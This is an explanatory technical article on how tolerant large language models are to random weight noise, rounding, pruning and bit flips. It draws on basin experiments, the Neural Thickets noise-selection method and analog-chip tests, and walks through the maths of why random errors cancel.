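# Tolerance of large language models to random noise and damage in their parameters

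## What counts as damage to a model's parameters, and how is tolerance measured?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that it multiplies and adds to turn an input into a prediction. Tolerance to noise and damage means how far those numbers can move from their trained values before the predictions get worse. This matters in practice because weights can change after training. Engineers round them to fewer digits so that a model fits in less memory, or delete some of them outright. Memory chips occasionally corrupt a stored bit. Retraining on new data also shifts the weights and sometimes makes the model lose old abilities. Testing tolerance requires access to the weights, so nearly all the published evidence comes from models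 whose developers have released them, mostly models with one billion to about thirty billion parameters.

A model's weights stay the same for every input, while its activations are numbers it computes as it processes a particular input. An error in a stored weight (a memory fault) therefore affects every calculation that uses the weight until someone reloads it, whereas an error in an activation (a computation fault) affects one calculation. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Gemma-7B, three open models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models' average score on HumanEval, a test that asks for short programs, was 42.4% with no fault. It fell to 40.2% after a computation fault during prompt processing and to 38.2% after a memory fault at that stage.

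### One token through one layer

Tracing a single token helps show where a damaged weight does harm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of Meta's Llama family, which later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow.

The model looks the token up in a table to get its hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block normalizes a copy of the hidden state, computes something from the copy, and adds the result back to the original.

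h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

RMSNorm divides the list by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries, so every hidden state enters a block at the same overall size. Only its direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries, makes a difference to what the block computes. (An error that merely stretched the whole list would disappear at this step.)

Attention passes information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's normalized state into a query, a key and a value. The block compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. It does this many times in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines the results into a list the same length as the hidden state.

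The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Its gate-projection and up-projection matrices each map the normalized hidden state to a vector that is usually three or four times as wide. The block then applies SiLU to the gate-projection's output. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The block multiplies the result entry by entry with the up-projection's output, and a third matrix, the down-projection, maps the product back to the width of the hidden state.

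y = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

The layer's output is then the sum x + u + y, in the notation of *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), where x is the incoming hidden state, u is what attention adds, and y is what the feed-forward block adds.

In Gemma-7B, the down-projection in each layer is a 3,072 by 24,576 matrix with about 75 million weights. Each number it produces is a sum of 24,576 products, and each weight multiplies one internal entry and contributes to exactly one position of the hidden state. When Huang and colleagues placed computation faults in different parts of the last layer, those in the down-projection did the most harm, lowering accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 7 to 10 points depending on the model. Their explanation is that expanding a vector spreads an error out, while shrinking it concentrates the error. That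 is plausible, but they compared only a handful of components, which differ in more than their dimensions.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because blocks only add to the hidden state, an error that one block introduces stays unless a later block cancels it.

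### Four kinds of random damage

Gaussian weight noise adds an independent random number from a bell curve to every weight. The absolute version uses the same standard deviation, σ (sigma), for all weights, so a weight w becomes w + σz, where z is a draw from the standard bell curve. In the relative version, the noise is proportional to the weight, so w becomes w(1 + ηz), where η (eta) sets the strength. Absolute noise is large compared with the many weights near zero and small compared with the few large ones. Relative noise leaves zero weights unchanged and, on average, changes the largest weights most.

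Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added absolute noise to the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They drew one random direction across all the weights and moved the model along it in growing steps. Different draws gave nearly identical results, so it is reasonable to speak of a model's tolerance to noise in general.

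Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a nearby allowed value. If the weight lies within the allowed range, the error is at most half the gap between neighbouring values. The errors are deterministic, since rounding the same file twice gives the same result. But plain rounding to the nearest value ignores what each weight does, and its errors scatter much as noise would. More careful methods use sample text to steer errors to where they do little harm, so the result is a poor substitute for random damage.

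Deletion, or pruning, sets weights to zero, either individually or in whole neurons or layers. Random pruning removes each weight with the same probability p. In practice, engineers nearly always choose what to remove, and the simplest method is to remove the weights with the smallest magnitude.

Bit flips turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The usual measure of this damage is the bit error rate (BER), the probability that any given bit flips. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, so a BER of one in a billion means about 112 flips. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. In the common 16-bit formats, flipping the last bit changes a weight by less than one percent, while flipping an exponent bit, which sets the scale of the number, can multiply the weight by tens of thousands. Noise and rounding add small errors to every weight, whereas bit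 flips leave almost all weights unchanged but may give one a very large error.

Damage chosen for its effect differs from random damage. Chen and colleagues also searched their three models for the worst-case direction, which is the change that lowers the benchmark score most for the same total size as the random noise. They repeatedly nudged the weights toward worse performance and rescaled the change to the fixed size. This search finds a very bad direction, though not provably the worst one. An attacker who picks which bits to flip is also choosing damage for its effect.

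### Perplexity, multiple choice and generated answers

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For each token of the text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, average the logarithms, change the sign and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

The average inside the brackets is the loss that training minimizes, so perplexity is the same loss on a different scale (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to spreading the probability evenly over ten tokens. Chance level is therefore roughly the size of the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, but perplexity has no upper limit, and a damaged model that puts high confidence on wrong tokens can score worse than chance. Intact models score in the single digits on standard test text. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens,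 so a damaged model is best compared with its own undamaged version.

Multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write an answer. In the usual version, described in *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), the model gets credit if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Random guessing would score about 25% on four-option tests such as MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 50% on two-option tests such as BoolQ.

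Accuracy can overstate how much ability a damaged model retains unless it is compared with chance. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, set a few unusually large activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B. Perplexity went to infinity, and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69% to 37%. Three of the tests have two options and the other two have four, so random guessing averages 40%. The damaged model therefore did no better than chance, even though it kept about half its original accuracy.

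A task that the undamaged model can barely do is a poor test of its tolerance to damage. Huang and colleagues included XCOPA, a two-option test in several less widely used languages, on which their three undamaged models averaged 56%. Faults hardly changed the score because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Generated-answer accuracy requires the model to write out its answer. A script then extracts the final number from a maths solution or runs the model's program against a set of tests. Random guessing scores practically zero. Writing out an answer is harder because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so a single wrong token can make everything after it wrong.

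These measures can give very different results for the same damage. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few unusually important weights in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The larger model's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, not far from the roughly 50,000 it would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability. But its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, which leaves about three quarters of its margin above chance. A model can answer such a question correctly by giving the right answer only slightly more probability than each of the three wrong ones. The smaller model's perplexity rose by a similar factor, 3,663, but its accuracy fell to 27%, close to chance, so the ARC-Easy results alone would suggest that only the smaller model had broken.

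The choice of measure also changes the shape of the curve. Chen and colleagues found that, as noise grows, scores for generated answers stay flat and then collapse, whereas a score based on probabilities declines smoothly from the start. They use this difference to explain why earlier work reported a gradual decline where they saw a sudden collapse. The scores for generated answers stay flat partly because each answer is marked right or wrong, so a small loss of confidence does not show. Chen and colleagues argue that this is not the full explanation, because the models' wording often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

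Benchmark accuracy is similarly insensitive to rounding. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weight matrices in the layers of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points, but the model's most probable next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from WinoGrande, a two-option test of working out what a sentence refers to, where the model lost 2.4 points.

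Measures that work directly on probabilities tend to agree with each other. *QAM-W* (Sharma and Dobek, 2026) compared the change in perplexity with KL divergence, which measures how far the damaged model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Across 37 combinations of model and rounding method, the two measures gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.99).

A statement like "the model tolerates noise up to σ = 0.003" is incomplete without the test used and the size of the drop in performance that counts as failure.

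### Relative error energy

Comparing noise with deletion, or either with rounding, requires a common unit. The simplest is relative error energy, the summed squared change in the weights divided by their summed squared values:

E = Σ(w′ − w)² / Σw²

Absolute Gaussian noise changes each weight by σz, where z is a standard normal variable, so the squared change averages σ². Summed over N weights, the numerator of E is about Nσ². Trained weights average close to zero, so the denominator, the sum of their squares, is about Ns², where s is the standard deviation of the weights. Therefore E ≈ (σ/s)². For relative noise of scale η, E ≈ η².

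E is the sum of the squared changes to the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Deleting a weight w adds w² to the numerator, so if each weight is deleted at random with probability p, E equals p on average, whatever the distribution of the weights.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation s of 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, or 10% of s. Then E = 0.1² = 0.01, the same E as deleting 1% of the weights at random. E grows with the square of the noise level, so noise at 30% of s matches deleting 9% of the weights, and noise at 50% matches deleting 25%. Rounding Qwen3-32B to 4 bits gives an E of about 0.009, close to that of the 10% noise.

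Deleting the smallest weights removes much less energy than deleting the same number at random. If the weights follow a bell curve, deleting the smallest half removes about 7% of the energy, against 50% for a random half. No simple formula gives the energy of bit flips, because one flip can outweigh all the others. A flip that multiplies a weight of size s by 256 has the energy of about 65,000 random deletions. In a model with seven billion weights, that flip still gives an E of less than one in a hundred thousand.

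E is a limited measure because it depends only on the total size of the change, not on which weights changed or in which direction. Most of the surprises in how models respond to damage come from those two factors. For example, zeroing a few weights in OLMo-7B produces a very small E, but it raised perplexity more than 4,000-fold.

The direction of an error matters because a weight affects the output only through the activation it multiplies. Sharma and Dobek derive that, if the inputs are uncorrelated, the expected squared error in a matrix's output is the sum over all weights of r²(Δw)², where Δw is the change in a weight and r² is the average squared activation it multiplies. The same weight error therefore does much more damage where activations are large than where they are near zero. They compared the relative error in the output with the relative error in the weights for the 96 feed-forward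 matrices of Mistral-7B. For AWQ, a common rounding method, the ratio of output error to weight error ranged from 0.55 to 5.5 across the matrices. GPTQ, which adjusts its rounding to sample activations, had a median ratio of 0.57, so its output error was typically little more than half what the size of its weight errors would suggest.

Training also affects tolerance. Chen, Beyer and colleagues applied their 4-bit rounding to a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-32B. The relative error in the weights was almost the same as in the trained model, but the error in the final hidden state was 5.5 times larger.

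The starkest case is a change in the worst-case direction, which is found by search and constructed to have the same energy as random noise. In the three models that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested, random changes at some noise levels left every benchmark score unchanged, but a change in the worst-case direction destroyed all the measured abilities even at the smallest step they plotted.

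## How much random noise can a model absorb before it fails?

Weak random noise has almost no effect on a trained model, but past a certain strength, the model's abilities disappear over a narrow range of noise levels. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models' trained refusal of harmful requests when they moved the weights of popular open models in random directions. Close to the trained weights, the models stayed as safe as before, but farther out, safety collapsed abruptly. They called the region where safety held steady a "safety basin".

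*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the basin work, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on basic ability, mathematics and programming as well as safety. The models performed almost identically throughout the basin but lost all of these abilities outside it. The programming score had fallen to zero by σ = 0.006.

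A few random directions could all be harmless by chance, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score intact at σ = 0.01. If only 90% of directions were harmless, the chance of drawing n harmless ones in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 44, so an unbroken run of 44 harmless draws would support the claim. Even if the claim is true, up to one random direction in ten could do damage, and the claim does not cover directions that someone finds by searching.

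The σ of 0.01 in this test is hard to reconcile with the programming score, which had already reached zero at 0.006. Refusing may be easier than programming, because the first few words usually determine a refusal, while one wrong line can ruin a program. The 0.01 could also be a decimal-point error, since the paper gives another noise level as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in the appendix. The programming figure is the safer guide to where a model of this size stops being useful.

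### Why a gradual loss of confidence produces a cliff

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference between the sudden collapse of generated-answer scores and the smooth decline of probability scores. Suppose a model always writes the token with the highest final score, and the leading token is ahead of its closest rival by a gap Δ. Noise in the weights shifts both scores. If each shift is an independent random number with standard deviation τ, the difference between them has standard deviation τ√2, and the rival overtakes with probability

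P = Φ̄(Δ / (τ√2))

where Φ̄(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

Suppose the gap between the top token and its rival is 5 and an answer is 200 tokens long. With noise of τ = 1, the rival replaces the top token about once in 5,000 tokens, and 96% of answers are unchanged. At τ = 1.5, this happens about once in 110 tokens, and only 16% of answers are unchanged. At τ = 2, it happens once in 26 tokens, and fewer than one answer in a thousand is unchanged.

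A probability score behaves differently because it registers every narrowing of the gap, including those that leave the leading token in front.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it counts any changed token as a failure. A model can reword a solution and still reach the right number, as the basin experiments found. Real answers also mix easy tokens with large gaps and a few difficult ones with small gaps, so accuracy falls less abruptly as noise increases.

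### What a noise level means for the weights

Whether σ = 0.006 is a lot of noise depends on s, the standard deviation of the weights, because the relative error energy E is about (σ/s)². *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) shows that the weights within each matrix roughly follow a bell curve, but that s varies between matrices and between models. Among three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B had the largest s across all its projection matrices. Qwen2-1B had a small s in most matrices, and LLaMA3.2-1B had a relatively large s in those same matrices.

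There is therefore no single conversion from σ to E. The table shows E for three round values of s. The middle value, 0.02, is a common standard deviation for a model's initial random weights.

| Noise σ | E if s = 0.01 | E if s = 0.02 | E if s = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 0.005 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 0.006 | 36% | 9% | 2.25% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |

With s = 0.02, the noise that eliminated programming ability has an error energy of 9%, about ten times that of rounding Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. But this result varies sixteenfold across the columns, so it is only an estimate of scale.

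Because s varies, thresholds in σ are also hard to compare across model families. The same σ is a larger relative error in a model with smaller weights, and within one model the relative error is largest in the matrices with the smallest weights. Two models with different thresholds may therefore tolerate the same amount of noise relative to the size of their weights.

### Larger models and training for tolerance

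Chen and colleagues repeated their noise experiment on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that tolerance grows with size. The smallest models have little of the flat region, or basin, that appears as models get larger.

The basin also depends on the stage of training. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general text, creates a basin for basic ability. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, creates further basins inside it for mathematics, safety and programming. As noise grows, a model can therefore lose a specialized skill while keeping its basic ability. Chen and colleagues argue that retraining on harmless data should also preserve old abilities as long as the weights stay inside the basin.

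Developers can widen the basin deliberately by training with noise. Ordinary training minimizes the loss L at the current weights θ. Training with weight noise minimizes the average loss over noisy copies of them, usually by adding fresh noise before computing each update. For small noise, that average is approximately

E[L(θ + σz)] ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂θᵢ²

The noise averages to zero, so the first-order term cancels and leaves the sum of the curvatures, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward as each weight moves. Training with noise therefore pushes the weights toward flatter regions of the loss. Chen and colleagues enlarged the basin about fivefold in this way. They credit over-parameterization, meaning that large models have many more weights than the task needs and so have room to find a flatter solution. If the fivefold gain is in σ, the basin tolerates 25 times the error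 energy.

### When noise improves a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked whether random noise ever makes a model better. They made 1,000 noisy copies each of Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using absolute noise at σ = 0.005. They scored the copies on GSM8K (school maths word problems), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and olympiad problems. Their measure, solution density, is the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

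δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, no noisy copy matched or beat the original's score on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown.

The lower end of this range is strong evidence about tolerance, because noise that hurts every copy of a small model clearly moves the copies outside its basin. The upper end, 64%, is mostly evidence that noise of σ = 0.005 is harmless to the largest model. If noise changed a few right and wrong answers without doing any harm on average, about half the copies would still score at least as well as the original, and ties would raise the share somewhat. The share of copies that gained five points or more also rose with model size, which is better evidence of real improvement.

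The gains were mostly specific to one task. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and measured how much the rankings disagreed. Their measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation between tasks, so it is zero when the rankings are identical and about one when they are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size. A noisy copy of a large model might do unusually well at mathematics and badly at chemistry, even though its average performance has barely changed.

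They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, noisy copies produced many different continuations, some of them better than the original's. When they trained it only on straight lines, it already predicted lines almost perfectly, and its noisy copies differed little from one another. An untrained network barely responded to noise of the same size. In this toy setting, then, sensitivity to noise reflected how many different behaviours the network had learned.

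Gan and Isola turned the observation into a training method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each on 200 examples of the target task, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers by voting. Across models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of training computation, although it must run 50 models to produce each answer.

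Some of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers. The RandOpt version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola do not think the noise was uncovering deliberately hidden ability, known as sandbagging, because RandOpt also worked on the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

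#### The October 2026 reply

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then replaced the weight noise with a random number added to the final score of each token in the vocabulary. Each "copy" of the model had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every word and every question. A copy might, for example, slightly favour one way of opening a solution. They selected copies and took votes exactly as before.

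Output noise worked about as well as weight noise. With 1,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, output noise raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise. A fairer comparison used Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 copies of each kind, on four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, while output noise was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three.

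On the stronger models, most of the improvement came from voting. A majority vote over fifty ordinary random answers from the unmodified OLMo model scored 92.0% on Countdown, compared with 91.8% for weight noise and 91.6% for output noise. Selection mattered more for weak models. On the same task, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9% with voting alone and 33.2% with weight noise and selection.

Dufour and colleagues also checked whether the selected copies were special. On 200 Countdown problems not used in the selection, the best copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen noisy copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. The single best copy gained 11 points on the examples used to choose it but only 2.4 on the test set. The directions of the selected copies were as unrelated to each other as any random pair. When they averaged the selected copies' weights into one model, most of the gain disappeared.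 The 69.4% for randomly chosen copies is also direct evidence of tolerance, since mild weight noise did not lower this model's score on average.

They then looked at how weight noise affects the output. For small noise, the change in the final scores should be proportional to σ, and calculus can predict the change for any particular draw of noise. They compared this prediction with the actual change in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, counting only the positions where noise changed the most probable token.

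| Weight noise σ | Changes that the proportional approximation reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At σ = 0.001, the level Dufour and colleagues used for their weight-noise copies, noise acts almost like a small random change to the output. By σ = 0.006 this is no longer true, and errors inside the network are interacting. Programming ability had also disappeared by σ = 0.006 in the basin experiments. The models differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the basin ends at roughly the noise level where changes in the output stop being proportional to the noise.

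The same table shows the reply's limits. Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005, where the proportional approximation accounts for well under half of the changes. They found the highest density at 32 billion parameters, but Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion. The reply shows that RandOpt's gains don't require special models near the original, but it doesn't establish what the noisy copies of the largest models were doing.

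Adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct raised its Countdown score from 66.6% to 90.8%, and adding noise to a single component of its first layer produced at least 85% of that gain. Noise in components that write directly into the hidden state, such as the down-projection, produced all of it. Noise in the query and key matrices produced the least, because the softmax that turns attention scores into shares weakens their errors.

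### Noise proportional to each weight

Noise tolerance matters in practice for analog chips, which store each weight as a physical property of a memory cell and multiply inside the memory to save the energy of moving data. The cells are imprecise, and the error tends to grow with the size of the stored weight. This corresponds to relative noise of strength η, with an error energy of η².

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this noise to compare two ways of generating text. An ordinary (autoregressive) model writes tokens from left to right and never revises them. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, first with the tokens it is most confident about, then with the less certain ones once more of the text is in place. For each test, they drew one set of weight errors and kept it fixed throughout, as it would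 be on a real chip. They added no noise to the token table or the final scoring matrix.

Feng and colleagues tested two diffusion models (LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B) and two autoregressive models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on eight benchmarks. Without noise, the autoregressive models scored higher. Their lead disappeared at a noise level of η = 0.1 and reversed at stronger noise. By η = 0.3 the diffusion models led on every benchmark, by 20 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and by 45 on GSM8K. Some of the gap between two noisy models can exist before any noise is added, so Feng and colleagues separated that part from the effect of the noise on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, at η = 0.2. The diffusion models lost less accuracy to the noise itself.

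They also ran the main matrix multiplications on a cluster of 16 analog chips, with an effective noise level of η = 0.15. The table gives the results and the researchers' provisional estimate of the noise at which quality falls by 2%. The smaller models are size-matched pairs that they trained for a controlled comparison.

| Model | Measure | No noise | η = 0.15 | η for a 2% loss | Error energy at that η |
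|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45M autoregressive | loss | 3.412 | 3.451 | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| 45M diffusion | loss | 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.27 | 7.3% |
| 125M autoregressive | loss | 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.28 | 7.8% |
| 125M diffusion | loss | 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.58 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K accuracy | 74.8% | 51.2% | 0.03 | 0.09% |
| LLaDA-8B | GSM8K accuracy | 70.2% | 62.8% | 0.09 | 0.81% |

The noise limits in the table are far lower for the 8-billion-parameter models than for the tiny ones, but they aren't directly comparable because they use different measures. The tiny models' limit is a 2% rise in average loss, which reflects a mild loss of confidence. The larger models are judged on GSM8K accuracy, which requires them to stay coherent over hundreds of consecutive tokens. In pairs tested with the same measure, the 125-million-parameter models tolerated more noise than the 45-million ones, and diffusion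 models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much as their autoregressive counterparts.

Llama-3-8B's threshold of 0.03 is surprisingly low. Noise at that level has about a tenth of the error energy of 4-bit rounding in Qwen3-32B, which lowered that model's average score by less than half a point. Possible explanations are that Qwen3-32B is four times larger, that its score averaged six benchmarks, and that relative noise mostly affects the largest weights. Llama-3-8B also declined fairly gradually, still solving half the problems at η = 0.15, which does not look much like the flat floor and sudden drop in the basin experiments.

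Feng and colleagues argue that diffusion models tolerate noise better than autoregressive models because they can postpone the decisions that noise is most likely to spoil, while an autoregressive model cannot undo its early mistakes. To test the effect of timing, they forced models to settle a token early or late while holding the prompt, noise and number of rounds constant. Delaying the decision from the start to the eighth round cut the rate of later mismatches from 83.5% to 26.5% in the 45-million-parameter model and from 85% to 30% in the 125-million-parameter model, which supports their explanation. Averaging of errors over repeated rounds doesn't seem to be the cause, because drawing new noise in every round should then have helped, and it didn't.

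LLaDA-8B's extra tolerance depends on generating text in many rounds. At η = 0.15, it lost 40.4% of its GSM8K accuracy with 64 rounds and only 3.9% with 512, but the longer run took nearly eight times as much time and energy. The comparison with Llama-3-8B is also uneven, because their prompts contained different numbers of worked examples and Llama had trained on 6.5 times as many tokens. The matched small models avoid these problems, but they show the advantage only in loss, not in generated answers.

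State-space models replace attention with a running summary that they update at every token. *HPD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested Mamba, a family of such models, with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. As the noise rose to a standard deviation of 0.05, the smallest model's perplexity rose from roughly 36 to 45. Larger models suffered less, as with transformers. This noise level is more than eight times the level by which transformers had lost the ability to write programs. However, the paper does not specify whether the noise was scaled to the weights, and measuring perplexity is a much milder test than requiring a working program.

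In the 130-million-parameter model, noise in most components had little effect, but noise in the output projections raised perplexity steeply, and the last few blocks were much more sensitive than the rest. The researchers therefore split the last output projection into two factors and ran one of them on exact digital hardware. At a noise level of 0.05, this removed about 90% of the rise in perplexity for the smallest Mamba model but less than 6% for the largest, so most of the remaining damage in the largest model must come from somewhere else.

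## Why does random noise mostly cancel out?

Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of thousands of products of weights and activations. Random noise in the weights adds errors with random signs to these products, so the errors largely cancel in the sum. The products that carry the signal cancel much less, because training has fitted the weights to the activations they multiply.

### Signal and noise in one sum

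Take one row of a weight matrix, w, with n entries, and a list of n activations, x. The output is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If we add an independent random number εᵢ with standard deviation σ to each weight, the output changes by ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ. Because the terms are independent, their variances add, so this error has variance σ²(x₁² + … + xₙ²). Its standard deviation is σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²) is the length of x. If all the errors pushed the output in the same direction, and the activations were of similar size, the total error would be about √n times larger.

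The signal depends on the angle θ between w and x:

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ ≈ s√n ‖x‖ cos θ

Here s is the standard deviation of the weights, as before. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

signal / noise ≈ (s/σ) √n cos θ

Suppose n = 4,096, s = 0.02 and σ = 0.005, so a typical error is a quarter the size of a typical weight. Then s/σ is 4, √n is 64, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 256 cos θ. With an alignment (cos θ) of 0.2, the signal is about 51 times the noise. If w were unrelated to x, the alignment would typically be about 1/√n, or 1/64, by chance, and the signal would be only 4 times the noise, the same as for a single weight. Width therefore helps only where the learned weights line up with their inputs.

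The difference is larger when measured as relative error energy, E. The noise has an E of 6.25%, and so does an unaligned output, but the error in the aligned output has only 0.04% of the signal's energy.

The alignment comes from training. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x, so each training step moves the row along the activations of the current examples, although modern optimizers also rescale the step. Over many steps, the row aligns with recurring inputs, unlike a randomly initialized row. This fits the finding by Chen, Beyer and colleagues that 4-bit rounding caused a 5.5 times larger error in the final hidden state of an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B than in the trained model.

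Width does not fully explain why larger models tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model's hidden states have 5,120 entries and the smaller model's have 3,584, so if s and alignment are equal, the formula predicts a basin only about 1.2 times as wide. The larger model also has 64 layers instead of 28, so errors can arise at more points. Better alignment or larger gaps between the leading token and the alternatives could explain the remaining difference, but the experiment does not separate these two effects.

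### From one sum to a stack of layers

The noise in each row of a matrix is independent, so a noisy matrix adds an error to the hidden state that points in a random direction. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the combined error grows only as the square root of the number of errors. In a model with 32 layers of two blocks each, 64 errors of equal size combine into an error about 8 times as large as one of them, not 64 times. The next block's weights, which training has aligned with the signal, align with such an error only by chance.

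Each block adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a damaged block corrupts only one contribution among many. Its error stays in the hidden state, but where the hidden state's norm grows from layer to layer, an early error becomes a smaller share of the normalized input to later blocks. RMSNorm itself removes very little random error. It cancels only the part that points along the hidden state, which is about 1/4,096 of a random error's energy when the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions.

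Blocks can also amplify an error. Relative to the signal, an error that grew by 5% in each of 64 blocks would end up 23 times as large, while one that shrank by 5% in each would fall to 4% of its original size. Dufour and colleagues added noise to one block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at a time and found that later blocks produced more of the voting gain than earlier ones. This hints that the blocks do not amplify errors strongly, since strong amplification should have favoured early blocks, but the voting gain is an indirect measure of how far the noise moved the output.

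Attention passes errors on differently because it has to select which tokens to draw from. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyses how similar the outputs of one attention layer are for two random inputs with correlation ρ. When the product of the query and key matrices is the identity matrix, each token attends to itself and the similarity is proportional to ρ. The similarity is also linear in ρ when the matrices have no particular structure. When the matrices direct each token to a specific other token, the similarity is the value from the first case multiplied by the probability that the attention pattern is the same for both inputs. A small error in the input therefore passes through in proportion, but an error that redirects attention brings in the wrong token's information.

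### The rise in the loss

The whole model can be treated as one function, the loss L, of its N weights. Near the trained weights θ, a small change ε alters the loss by approximately

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss for each weight. The Hessian H is an N by N matrix whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ are the curvatures of the loss along each single weight, and their sum is the trace, tr(H).

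Averaging over Gaussian noise cancels the slopes, as in training with noise. It also cancels all the products of two different errors, because their signs are independent, and leaves only the squares εᵢ², which average σ²:

average rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² tr(H)

*Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the trace of the Hessian is almost always positive during training, so a random step usually raises the loss. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) proves a version in which each weight has its own noise level σᵢ and the rise is ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢσᵢ². With relative noise, σᵢ is proportional to the size of the weight, so the curvature of the largest weights dominates. The proof bounds the remaining error by a constant times the cube of the noise level, but that constant grows with the number of weights, so the bound guarantees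 almost nothing for a model with billions of them.

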